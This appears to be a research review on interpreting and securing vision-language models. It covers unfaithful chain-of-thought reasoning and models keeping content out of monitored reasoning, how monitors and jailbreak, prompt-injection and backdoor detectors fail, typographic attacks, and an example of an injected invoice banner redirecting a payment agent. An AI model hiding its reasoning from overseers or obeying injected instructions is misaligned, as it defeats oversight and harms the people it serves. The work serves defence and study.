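With 40,960 features per layer (e = 16, d = 2,560 and L = 34), a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 3 4B would have about 66 billion parameters, compared with about 7 billion for ordinary transcoders. The VLM itself has 4.3 billion. Google DeepMind's collection offers cross-layer transcoders only for the models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) made cross-layer transcoders more practical to train with *CLT-Forge*, a free library that divides the features among several GPUs and compresses the stored activations. They trained a transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, a text model, in 17 hours on eight H100s.

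The library also labels features automatically. It runs a large amount of text through the model, saves the passages that activate each feature most, and asks a language model to describe what they have in common. This could remove much of the manual work, but Yang and colleagues consider current automatic methods too expensive for VLMs. In text, one token and its context often make a feature's meaning clear, while showing a single visual pattern may take all 256 of an image's tokens.

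Automatic labels can also be convincing when there is nothing meaningful to describe. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on randomly initialised language models still received plausible explanations. A label is therefore more trustworthy if it correctly predicts which new images will activate the feature, and if changing the feature has the effect the label implies. Faster labelling also does not explain the frozen attention weights, which Draye and colleagues list as future work.

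Both VLM studies used Gemma 3 4B, so nobody knows how well their findings carry over to larger models or other designs. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's vision encoder and the unrestricted attention between its visual tokens may have complicated their graphs. Transcoders already exist for the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions, which makes a first comparison practical within the Gemma family. However, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team behind these transcoders has deprioritized fundamental research on such tools.

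## Does the model's written reasoning show how it decided?

Reviewers usually look first at a VLM's written reasoning, called a chain of thought, because getting it takes one prompt and anyone can read it. Tracing a decision through an attribution graph takes hours of computing and access to the weights. But the model produces its written reasoning by predicting tokens, as it does any other text, and the reasoning may not describe the computation behind the answer. For example, if Gemma 3 4B writes, "The top lamp is lit, so the light is red," this suggests that it relied on the lamp's position rather than its colour, which a heat map of the photo can't show. The model may still have relied on the colour.

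Reviewers of closed models may not see the original reasoning. When Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) tested closed models for *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, OpenAI gave them only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, and they had to prompt Gemini 2.5 to include its reasoning in the answer.

### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Written reasoning can influence the answer because every word the model writes becomes input for the next. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) likens the written reasoning of models trained to think at length to their internal activations, since training shapes both according to how they contribute to a rewarded answer. But a model may settle on an answer before it writes anything, in which case the reasoning plays no part in the decision.

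In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of 18 VLMs at different points and made them answer from what remained. On maths problems with diagrams, models trained to reason became steadily more accurate as the researchers kept more of the text, while the accuracy of ordinary instruction-tuned models changed little. Models often favoured their final answer before the reasoning began or within its first few steps, and later steps mostly made them more confident in it, even when that answer was wrong.

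The researchers also measured how often reasoning corrects an answer:

net gain = P(right after | wrong before) − P(wrong after | right before).

If reasoning corrects 30 of 100 wrong answers and makes 10 of 200 right ones wrong, the net gain is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. For the reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL, the net gain was highest when the text described most of the problem and fell as more of the information had to come from the picture. InternVL3.5 did not show this decline.

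A more direct test is to change the reasoning. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) planted false statements about the picture in the reasoning of ten VLMs. The models often adopted them, so the written reasoning did affect the answers. They recovered far less often when the contrary evidence was in an image than in text. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports a related pattern in ordinary reasoning, where remarks such as "Let me double-check the image" become rarer as the text goes on.

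### Planting a cue

A model's written reasoning can influence its answer yet omit other influences on that answer. To test for such omissions, researchers insert a cue that favours one answer, check whether the answer changes, and then look for the cue in the reasoning.

Balasubramanian and colleagues used 100 questions about which of two objects in a photo was closer to the camera. A coloured box marked each object. They made two versions of each question, one with a cue favouring the correct answer and one with the same cue favouring the wrong answer. Each text cue had a rough counterpart in the image.

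| Cue in the text | Cue in the image |
|---|---|
| A hint that names an answer | A hint written on the picture |
| Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| The order of the options | Which object is on the left |

Researchers tested 12 models and examined the reasoning in cases where a model answered correctly with the helpful cue and incorrectly with the misleading one. GPT-4.1 classified the reasoning by whether it relied on the cue, mentioned but discarded it, or left it out. The researchers counted reasoning as faithful only if it relied on the cue.

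Instruction-tuned models, and models trained to imitate examples of reasoning, almost never acknowledged relying on a cue. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, did so much more often, but less often for image cues than for text cues. They hardly ever acknowledged relying on a thicker box or the objects' positions.

The researchers also studied two cues that already existed in photo collections. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the background usually matches the bird. The models' reasoning acknowledged relying on the background 41% to 94% of the time. In CelebA, the task is to decide whether a celebrity is blond, and blond hair is more common among the women. Eleven of the twelve models never acknowledged relying on gender, and the other did so 1% of the time. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a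 cue when using it seems reasonable, such as using habitat to identify a bird.

Another explanation is that gender influenced the answers much less than the background did. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 96% to 64% when the background didn't match the bird, but only from 91% to 88% when gender pointed to the wrong hair colour. The CelebA figures also compare different photos, some of which may be harder. If gender played no part in most answers, reasoning that doesn't mention it is accurate.

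Some reasoning contradicted the model's final answer, which a reviewer could notice without knowing the cue. One model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then answered that the refrigerator was closer. Such contradictions were more common when the cue favoured the wrong answer and less common with image cues, which models also mentioned least.

### Mentioning a cue and still following it

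In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that mentions a misleading cue is less likely to be misled by it. They used four open models and computer-generated scenes of coloured polygons. They first added visual marks that suggested a wrong answer, then a text hint that suggested the same answer. The table includes only scenes that a model had answered correctly without cues.

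| Model | Scenes | Followed the marks | Followed without mentioning them | Followed marks and hint | Followed without mentioning either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 | 40 | 49 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 | 2 | 24 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 | 4 | 33 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 15 | 7 | 16 | 11 |

In three models, the hint caused more errors but fewer unacknowledged ones. With both cues present, Qwen3.5-9B mentioned at least one in all 48 scenes but followed them in half, so readers could not tell from the mention alone whether its answer was wrong.

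On photos with recoloured objects, the hint increased both kinds of error in all four models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the marks in 19 of 68 photos and followed the two cues together in 57. In at least 49 of those 57, it mentioned neither cue.

Reasoning that mentions one cue may also distract readers from another. On the polygons with both cues present, Qwen2.5-VL-7B made 49 errors, and in 35 of them its reasoning mentioned only the text hint. That reasoning could still be faithful, since the hint may have been enough to determine the answer. The marks-only condition is better evidence of unfaithfulness, because the model switched from a correct answer to the endorsed one in 44 scenes and its reasoning left out the marks in 40 of them. Rahimiakbar and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the model failed to perceive the marks as marks or failed to report them.

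Asking the model to disclose more did not reliably help. When the prompt asked it to give its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues, unacknowledged errors on 40 polygon scenes fell from 6 to 0, but the model still made 39 errors. On 65 photos, the error rate rose from 83.1% to 95.4%.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some VLMs do part of their reasoning without producing words. In latent visual reasoning, the model feeds its latest hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a word's vector. After several such steps, it returns to text. These hidden states can carry visual detail that is hard to put into words, but reviewers can't read them as they would written reasoning.

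Developers train these vectors to resemble the part of the picture that matters for the question. A common training objective is

L = L_text + λ · MSE(hₜ, vₜ),

where L_text is the usual error in predicting text, hₜ is the model's vector at step t, vₜ is the encoding of the relevant image region, and MSE is their mean squared difference. Researchers often judge the result by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They assume that a vector closer to the right region leads to better answers.

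In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) tested this assumption by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B in five ways on the same data. They evaluated the models on 191 multiple-choice questions about details in cluttered scenes. They used linear probes to predict the correct option from either the vector that the model fed back or the hidden state from which it produced its answer. They also set the vectors to zero to see whether accuracy changed.

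| Training | Cosine similarity | Accuracy | Probe on the vector | Probe at the answer | Change after zeroing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.555 | 70.2% | 32.5% | 69.1% | −2.6 |
| Noise added to the vectors | 0.556 | 71.7% | 41.9% | 66.0% | −2.6 |
| Vector objective dropped partway | 0.464 | 69.6% | 33.0% | 64.9% | −1.1 |
| Vectors in two stages | 0.777 | 57.1% | 35.6% | 50.2% | 0.0 |
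| Vectors in three stages | 0.769 | 57.1% | 34.6% | 48.7% | +2.1 |

The probes could recover little information about the answer from the vectors. They scored about the same as always choosing option A, the most common correct answer, which would score 37%. They did much better at the answer position, as expected, because the model computes its output from the state there.

The models barely used the vectors either. Zeroing them, adding noise or substituting vectors from another question never changed accuracy by more than 4.2 points (eight questions), and the largest change was an improvement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training objective affected accuracy by changing the language model's weights, not through the information in the vectors. Cosine similarity ranked the models badly because it measures how closely a vector matches its target, not whether the answer depends on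 that vector.

The two models with staged vectors had high similarity and low accuracy, and they produce almost all of the −0.94 correlation between similarity and accuracy. The correlation therefore doesn't show that greater similarity generally makes a model worse. Among the other three models, the one with the lowest similarity was also the least accurate. All five share one small base model, so other designs may make more use of their vectors. A reviewer could mistake a vector that closely matches the traffic light's lamp for evidence that the model examined the lamp, even if the answer would be the same without the vector.

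### Solving harder problems without visible reasoning

Ordinary models can also reason within their hidden states, without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

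Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

This evidence comes from maths problems, not image tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a broader set of 37 benchmarks, including science, code, language and puzzles, and estimates the time horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. It is therefore uncertain how far the trend extends to visual problems. But a VLM's written reasoning has never covered all of its visual processing, because the vision encoder finishes before the model writes its first word. If the model also needs fewer words to reason about the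 image, reviewers will have even less written reasoning to check.

AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models do this in normal use.

### What written reasoning can still reveal

Reviewers can check many statements in written reasoning against the picture. If the model writes that the top lamp is lit when it is actually the bottom one, they have found a specific error that no heat map would show as clearly. A model may also need to put some of its work into words to solve hard tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B solved far more of Dai and colleagues' card puzzles when it could write out its reasoning, so the text probably contributed to many of the correct answers.

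Written reasoning can also make misconduct much easier to detect. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* includes two tests in which GPT-6 Astra looked for sabotage by other AI agents. It detected 54% of cases from the agents' actions alone and 99% when it could also read their reasoning, with false alarms limited to 1.5%. This advantage would shrink if agents kept their plans out of their written reasoning.

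Internal methods can't yet replace the monitoring of written reasoning. Probes are too narrow and feature graphs are too slow. Attribution methods such as VTRACE can trace influence through the reasoning, but they can't supply a reason that the model left out. After OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, The Stack quoted Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that monitoring written reasoning "has no good substitute now".

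Reviewers can use the written reasoning to decide what to test. If it mentions a cue in the image, they can remove the cue and ask the question again. They still have to test for hidden influences when it mentions no cue, because models in the cue experiments often followed image cues that their reasoning left out.

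## Can the tools find and explain attacks made through images?

An attacker can deceive a VLM with a misleading word (a typographic attack), a hidden instruction or a planted trigger in an image. Interpretability tools might detect the attack, explain how it changed the answer, or show that an image or model is free of attacks. Researchers have made the most progress on typographic attacks, whose effects they can partly trace to specific attention heads.

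That work began with *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), in which Goh and colleagues examined single neurons in CLIP. Some responded to the same concept in different forms. One responded to photos of spiders, the comic character Spider-Man and the written word "spider". If a neuron responds to both an object and its name, later layers can't distinguish the two from that neuron alone. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

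### Where CLIP reads the word

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (*Dyslexify*, 2025) looked for the components behind such errors. They took photos of 100 kinds of object, overlaid each with the wrong object's name, and ran them through five sizes of CLIP, which all gather information about the whole image in a CLS token. At every layer, they trained one linear probe to read the object from this token and another to read the written word.

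The object became gradually easier to read from layer to layer. The word was hard to read in the first half of the network, but accuracy then rose sharply and exceeded 99% at the final layer in every model. Attention layers generally made both the object and the word easier to read, while MLP layers tended to make them harder to read, so Hufe and colleagues searched the attention heads for the responsible components.

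### Choosing which heads to switch off

To find heads that attend to text, they added words to the bottom of 10,000 photos that originally contained little text. For each head h, they computed

T_h = Σₓ (attention from CLS to text patches in x) / (attention from CLS to all patches in x),

where x runs over the photos. If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the CLS token itself, 0.3 on the text and 0.1 on the rest of the picture, that photo adds 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 to its score. In the smallest model, only a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, and all were in the second half of the network.

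A high score shows where a head attends, but not whether it affects the answer. Hufe and colleagues tested this by going through the heads in order of score:

1. They switched off the next head, along with those already selected, by setting its contribution to the CLS token to zero.
2. If accuracy on attacked images didn't improve, they switched the head back on and moved to the next.
3. If accuracy improved and the total loss on clean images was below one percentage point, they left the head off.
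4. They stopped when the loss on clean images reached one point or when ten heads in a row brought no improvement.

The search selected between 4.5% and 10.1% of each model's heads. The table shows accuracy on images with a misleading word, and includes results for a simpler defence that finds and blurs text in the image.

| Model | Heads switched off | No defence | Dyslexify | Blurred text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
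| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Dyslexify's largest gain was 22.06 points, and accuracy on clean images of the same objects fell by less than one point. The heads were selected using artificial images, but accuracy also rose by 9 to 31 points on three sets of photos with handwritten notes stuck to real objects.

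For a more direct causal check, Hufe and colleagues left the selected heads on and changed their attention. They fixed the CLS token's attention to itself at a value α and divided the remaining 1 − α among the patches in their original proportions. Raising α weakened the attack and lowering α strengthened it. Some effect was likely, since the search had selected these heads because removing them helped. But the fact that the attack changed in both directions is good evidence that the heads carry the word from the patches to the CLS token.

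Switching off a model's text-reading heads can show whether it read the word on a sticker or only detected the sticker's colour, which a heat map leaves unclear. If this restores the correct answer, the model probably read the word.

### The cost of a model that can't read

A model that ignores misleading text also ignores useful text. Dyslexify lowered accuracy on a word-recognition test by 8 to 30 percentage points. ViT-L's accuracy, for instance, fell from about 66% to 36% when choosing from a short list of words. A model altered this way would be a poor choice for reading documents or road signs, or for moderating memes.

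Dyslexify's trade-off is better when a task requires no reading. Hufe and colleagues tested it on a version of CLIP adapted for diagnosing skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, misleading words in the images reduced the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify restored it to 81.4%.

Blurring the text did better than Dyslexify on attacked images at every model size, and changed accuracy on clean images by at most 0.3 points. It requires an extra text-detection step for every image and fails if the detector misses the text, whereas Dyslexify adds no work once someone has selected the heads. But Dyslexify's main advantage is that it explains the model's failure, so a user who only wants protection from the attacks tested here should probably still blur the text.

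Hufe and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks. They consider this infeasible because an attacker cannot use gradients to optimise written text against the defence. However, an attacker can use trial and error instead, so the defence's strength against someone who knows about it is still unknown.

Dyslexify also protects only the CLS token. Generative VLMs such as LLaVA pass the vectors of individual patches to the language model, so text in the image can still affect the answer.

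### Finding the heads with less data

Dyslexify's score measures how much a head attends to text, but not what it copies from there. In July 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) combined the two in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. They drew random directions u in the space of a head's value vectors. If Vⱼ is the component of patch j's value vector along u, and Aⱼ is the attention it receives, the head's output in that direction is F = Σⱼ AⱼVⱼ. The effect of slightly raising the attention score of patch j, before the softmax, is

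∂F/∂sⱼ = Aⱼ(Vⱼ − F).

A patch scores highly if the head attends to it and it contributes more than the average along u. The researchers discarded negative values and averaged the rest separately over text patches (m₊) and other patches (m₋). They then calculated m₊/(m₊ + m₋), averaged the result over many random directions and selected heads that stood out within their layer. The process took less than a minute and used 1,280 images with no object labels.

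When both methods had the same small amount of data, accuracy under attack averaged 6.1 points higher than with Dyslexify. On photos with handwritten notes, switching off just four heads raised ViT-H's accuracy from 53.4% to 66.5%, and switching off 15 raised it to 76.3%.

The gains were very small in complete VLMs. Liu and colleagues switched off text-reading heads in the vision encoders of seven models, including Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and asked questions about images with misleading text. Average accuracy rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points. In Gemma 3 4B, it rose from 44.35% to 46.07%. The language model receives many visual tokens and may recover the misleading text from information that other heads carry. An explanation that works for CLIP therefore covers only part of what happens in a generative VLM.

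In November, the same group published *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). They trained a sparse transcoder with a separate encoder for each head, which let them check what each head's features responded to. Images that activate a feature for Siamese cats look alike, whereas images that activate a feature for a written word may share only that word. The researchers therefore gave each feature a clarity score, the average similarity between CLIP's vectors for the images that activate it. Heads with many low-clarity features were likely to be processing text.

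The transcoders did not clearly improve protection. On one set of photos with handwritten notes, the untreated models averaged 55.1% in both studies. The July method raised this to 71.7%, and the two November versions raised it to 69.9% and 70.8%.

A further version switches off a selected head only when its output is unusually large. If φ is the size of the head's contribution to the CLS token, and μ and σ are its average and standard deviation on text-free images, the head goes off when

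(φ − μ)/σ > θ.

With heads chosen by clarity score, the gate reduced the average loss on clean images from 1.0 to 0.2 points. It also slightly weakened the defense, as accuracy on the photos with notes fell from 69.9% to 67.7%.

Unusual activity in these heads suggests that an image contains text, but the text may not be an attack. Hufe and colleagues found that the highest-scoring head in Dyslexify's smallest model was also active on many ordinary photos, apparently because the photos contained watermarks or copyright notices. A genuine road sign could activate these heads just as a misleading sticker would.

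### Detecting visual jailbreaks from hidden states

Visual jailbreaks and prompt injections are more varied than typographic attacks, and no one has traced them to a comparable set of attention heads. Researchers have instead built detectors that check whether an input looks malicious before the model answers.

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained theirs without any examples of attacks, as they describe in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*. A linear probe at each layer estimates the probability that the request is unsafe. The results from layers where the probe is at least 90% accurate form a list S. An autoencoder, trained only on the lists from safe inputs, tries to reproduce S, and the detector raises an alarm if the error

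δ = ‖Ŝ − S‖²

exceeds a threshold. The idea is that a jailbreak may change the model's final response but leave signs of an unsafe request in the middle layers.

The researchers trained the probes on only 100 pairs of safe and unsafe inputs, and the autoencoder on only 320 safe inputs. The detector's AUC was at least 0.9997 on five unseen attacks against three VLMs. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught at least 99.8% of the inputs from each attack.

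These results depend partly on which harmless inputs the researchers used. When they switched to MM-Vet2, a harder set of ordinary questions about images, the average AUC fell to between 0.97 and 0.98, and the lowest result for any attack was 0.89. One possible reason is that the probes learned to separate harmful requests from simple picture questions, which also differ from them in style. The probes may then misclassify harder questions as harmful merely because they are unlike the safe training examples.

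False alarms are a greater concern. For LLaVA, Liang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.075, which by design flagged 10% of a separate set of safe inputs. The average error on the harmless inputs of MM-Vet2 was 0.107, above the threshold. Given that average and a largest error of 0.747, at least 5% of these inputs must have triggered an alarm, and the true share is probably much larger. The researchers did not test attacks designed to manipulate the hidden states that their detector uses.

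### Comparing an input with known attacks

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) took a different approach in *SALLIE*, which covers both jailbreaks and prompt injections. They ran about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious inputs through a VLM and stored the hidden state of the last token at each layer. For a new input, SALLIE finds the k stored states most similar to the new one and calculates the share that came from malicious inputs. It then averages this share over a range of layers ℒ:

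p = (1/|ℒ|) Σ_{l∈ℒ} (malicious neighbours at layer l)/k.

SALLIE raises an alarm if p reaches a threshold. Azov and colleagues chose the threshold to miss as few attacks as possible on validation data while limiting false alarms to 0.1%. They then tested SALLIE on images from different sources. The table includes two alternatives: HiddenDetect, an earlier hidden-state detector, and GPT-4.1 mini, which judged whether each input was malicious.

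| Detector | Visual jailbreaks missed | Image injections missed | False alarms on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE on Gemma 3 4B | 24% | 32% | 0% |
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| SALLIE on SmolVLM2 | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| HiddenDetect | 100% | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 23% | 0.2% |

The results varied greatly between models. With the settings that missed the fewest attacks on Phi-3.5's validation images, SALLIE raised false alarms about 100 times as often on the test images as on the validation images. It detected almost all attacks on Phi-3.5 with no false alarms when the researchers instead used settings chosen jointly for Gemma 3 and Phi-3.5 and adjusted only the threshold to Phi-3.5.

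An average detection rate can also hide a complete failure. On Gemma 3 4B, SALLIE caught 99% of injections from one source but missed all 140 from another. Those 140 were malicious prompts that Azov and colleagues had turned into images with a layout absent from the training data. When they averaged the hidden states over all tokens instead of using only the last token's, they caught 76% of these images. The hidden states therefore contained signs of the attacks that the original detector had missed.

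HiddenDetect's results depend heavily on the test. It did poorly in Azov and colleagues' tests, but Liang and colleagues had measured an average AUC of 0.87 for it on the same LLaVA model. AUC covers all thresholds, including those with many false alarms, whereas Azov and colleagues chose a strict threshold and used different attacks. They tested SALLIE on existing attack collections, none of which was designed to beat it.

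### A detector outside the model

*SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also avoids real attack examples. Its detector uses CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt, not the hidden states of the VLM it protects. It could therefore screen inputs for a closed model, but it cannot show how an attack affected that model.

SelfGuard combines three warning signs: a mismatch between image and text, a strong resemblance to concepts on a list of harmful topics, and a suspicious format. The researchers trained it on harmless inputs and altered copies of them, such as copies with a swapped prompt or an inserted harmful term. On three benchmarks of real jailbreaks, it reached an AUC of 0.98.

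Jing and colleagues also tested SelfGuard on harmless but unusual inputs, such as long questions and prompts that follow a template. SelfGuard caught 99.1% of attacks but raised false alarms on 20.2% of the harmless inputs. Five other detectors had false-alarm rates of 27% to 40%. Jing and colleagues leave attacks that adapt fully to the detector for future work.

### Why most alarms may be false

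When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than real ones. In an invented example, one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless inputs. A million inputs would then include 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless inputs. The detector would catch 95 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, would be real.

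In general, if r is the share of inputs that are attacks, s is the share of attacks caught and f is the false-alarm rate, then

P(attack | alarm) = rs / [rs + (1 − r)f].

The table keeps r at 1 in 10,000 and s at 95%.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 199,980 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

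For at least half of its alarms to be real, the detector would need a false-alarm rate below about 1 in 10,500. Published tests are far too small to show a rate that low. SALLIE raised no false alarms on 460 harmless images when it used Gemma 3 4B, but Azov and colleagues calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 0.8%. By similar reasoning, a tester would need about 31,500 harmless inputs with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate is low enough.

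A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if an alarm only triggers a second check. If the second check also catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless images, about 47% of the images flagged by both checks are attacks. This assumes the two checks make independent errors, which is optimistic because an unusual but harmless image may set off both.

Benchmarks often contain about as many attacks as harmless inputs, which makes the problem hard to see. With equal numbers, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

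### Looking for backdoors

A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger. A reviewer who compares a suspect model's attention maps with a clean model's on a few normal examples could easily miss it. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) reports such a comparison, made with the LVLM-Interpret tool. Both models correctly answered a question about the colour of a cat's tie in an ordinary picture, and their attention was similar in the deeper layers.

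Some methods look for more systematic differences. *EntropyScan* (2026) measures how concentrated a model's attention is on particular parts of an image. It first rescales the attention weights on the visual tokens so that they add up to 1:

pᵢ = Aᵢ / Σⱼ Aⱼ, with j running over the visual tokens.

The method separates the pattern of attention within the picture from the total attention the picture receives. It then computes the entropy of the attention weights within the picture, which is low when attention falls on a few tokens and high when it is spread out. An unusual value at some layers suggests that the whole model may contain a backdoor.

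*DetectViT* (2026) instead checks individual inputs for unusual disagreement between attention heads in the vision encoder. Checking the encoder is sensible because developers reuse encoders, so one poisoned encoder can pass its backdoor to many VLMs.

Hidden states can also reveal when a trigger is active. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) tests a detector that learns how hidden states normally change from layer to layer. In BLIP, which the paper uses to match images and text, the detector caught 1,386 of 1,500 triggered inputs (92.4%) and raised false alarms on 9.93% of clean inputs. In Qwen3-VL, it caught all 500 triggered prompts, with a false alarm rate of 2.6%.

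After an alarm, that method also uses attribution to identify the word in the prompt that contributed most to the unusual hidden states, which can expose the trigger. A reviewer can then remove the word and check whether the behaviour disappears. An alarm alone does not prove that the model has a backdoor, since a harmless input may also produce unusual states. The triggers in these tests were words, so the detection rates may not apply to triggers in images.

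*HalluProbe* (2026) looks for backdoors without interpreting the model's internal states. It encourages a VLM to hallucinate and counts how often the model invents each word. A backdoor can make the model favour the attacker's chosen output even without the trigger, so it is a warning sign if one invented word is far more frequent than the next.

### When there is no alarm

An input that raises no alarm can seem very safe. In the earlier example, the detector misses five attacks and correctly passes 989,901 harmless inputs, so only about one in 198,000 inputs it passes is an attack.

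But this calculation assumes that the detector catches 95% of the attacks people actually use. SALLIE on Gemma 3 4B caught 99% of injections from one source and none from another. If attackers used only the kind it misses, about one in 9,900 inputs without an alarm would be an attack, which is no better than having no detector. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and if each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past a detector, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds.

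A backdoor scan that finds nothing has the same weakness. It may rule out backdoors that produce the pattern the scan measures, if the scan rarely misses such backdoors in tests on models known to have them. It is weak evidence against a backdoor that leaves attention and hidden states normal until a trigger appears, and reviewers cannot test every possible trigger.

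## What does a security review need, and how much of it can the tools supply?

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay its invoices. The agent receives a screenshot, and a VLM chooses an action, such as clicking a button or typing an account number. The computer carries out the action and returns a new screenshot, and this repeats until the task is done. Every web page, email and scanned document on the screen becomes input to the model, so an outsider who can get a picture onto the screen can try to give the agent instructions. For example, an attacker could add a banner to a scanned invoice that lists their own account number as the supplier's new bank details.

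Before the company deploys the agent, a reviewer needs to know whether an image can take it over, whether investigators could find the cause of an incident, whether a fix would remove that cause, and whether failures that nobody has tested for could remain.

### Can an image take over the agent?

Attacking the agent is the most direct way to find out whether it can be taken over. One success proves that it can, and repeated attempts show how often attacks succeed. These tests don't require access to the model's weights.

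Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports attack success rates on a benchmark of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent processes. The security company Gray Swan built the benchmark with several AI developers, AISI and AISI's US counterpart. Participants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios that involved coding, using software tools or operating a computer through its graphical interface. The aim was to make agents do serious harm, such as leaking private data or sending money. The table shows how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once, based on 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models.

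| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

The Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol may have had some. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test.

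A reviewer can't work out the risk from repeated attacks using only the success rate of a single attempt. If attempts on Opus 5 were independent, a 0.2% success rate would grow to about 3% over 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 2.0%, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) therefore call for researchers to specify the number of attempts before testing.

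These rates also combine screenshots with other inputs. An agent might ignore an instruction in the text of a web page but follow the same words in a picture, or the reverse. The company would therefore need its own tests, with malicious words in different sizes, fonts and positions, and a plain-text version of each attack for comparison. The tests need this variety because a detector can fail completely on an unfamiliar layout, as SALLIE did.

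The benchmark's fixed attacks are another weakness. Anthropic warns that a model may resist known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. For coding tasks, it therefore also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with written reasoning, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The figures for Opus 4.8 were 7.03% and 23 scenarios.

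Anthropic considers this test generous to the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios and try many times. But Shade was trained against earlier models, so an attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might do better. OpenAI has also built an automated attacker, partly because its latest models had already reached the ceiling of common robustness tests, according to *GPT-Red* (2026).

With access to the weights, a tester can strengthen such tests by using gradients to search for pictures that make a harmful action more likely. But a search that finds nothing has limited value. If 1,000 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (with 95% confidence), and that limit applies only to attacks like the ones tested.

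### What caused a given incident?

If the agent pays the wrong account, an investigator first needs the exact screenshots, the prompt, the model version and a log of the agent's actions. The screenshots must be exact because small changes to an image can change what the model does. The investigator can then replay the incident with edited screenshots. Each version needs many runs because a model's output is normally partly random. The results in the table are invented.

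| Version of the screenshot | Wrong payments in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Original, with the banner | 46 |
| Banner covered | 0 |
| Banner of the same size and colours, with harmless words | 1 |
| Same words in plain type, without the banner | 44 |

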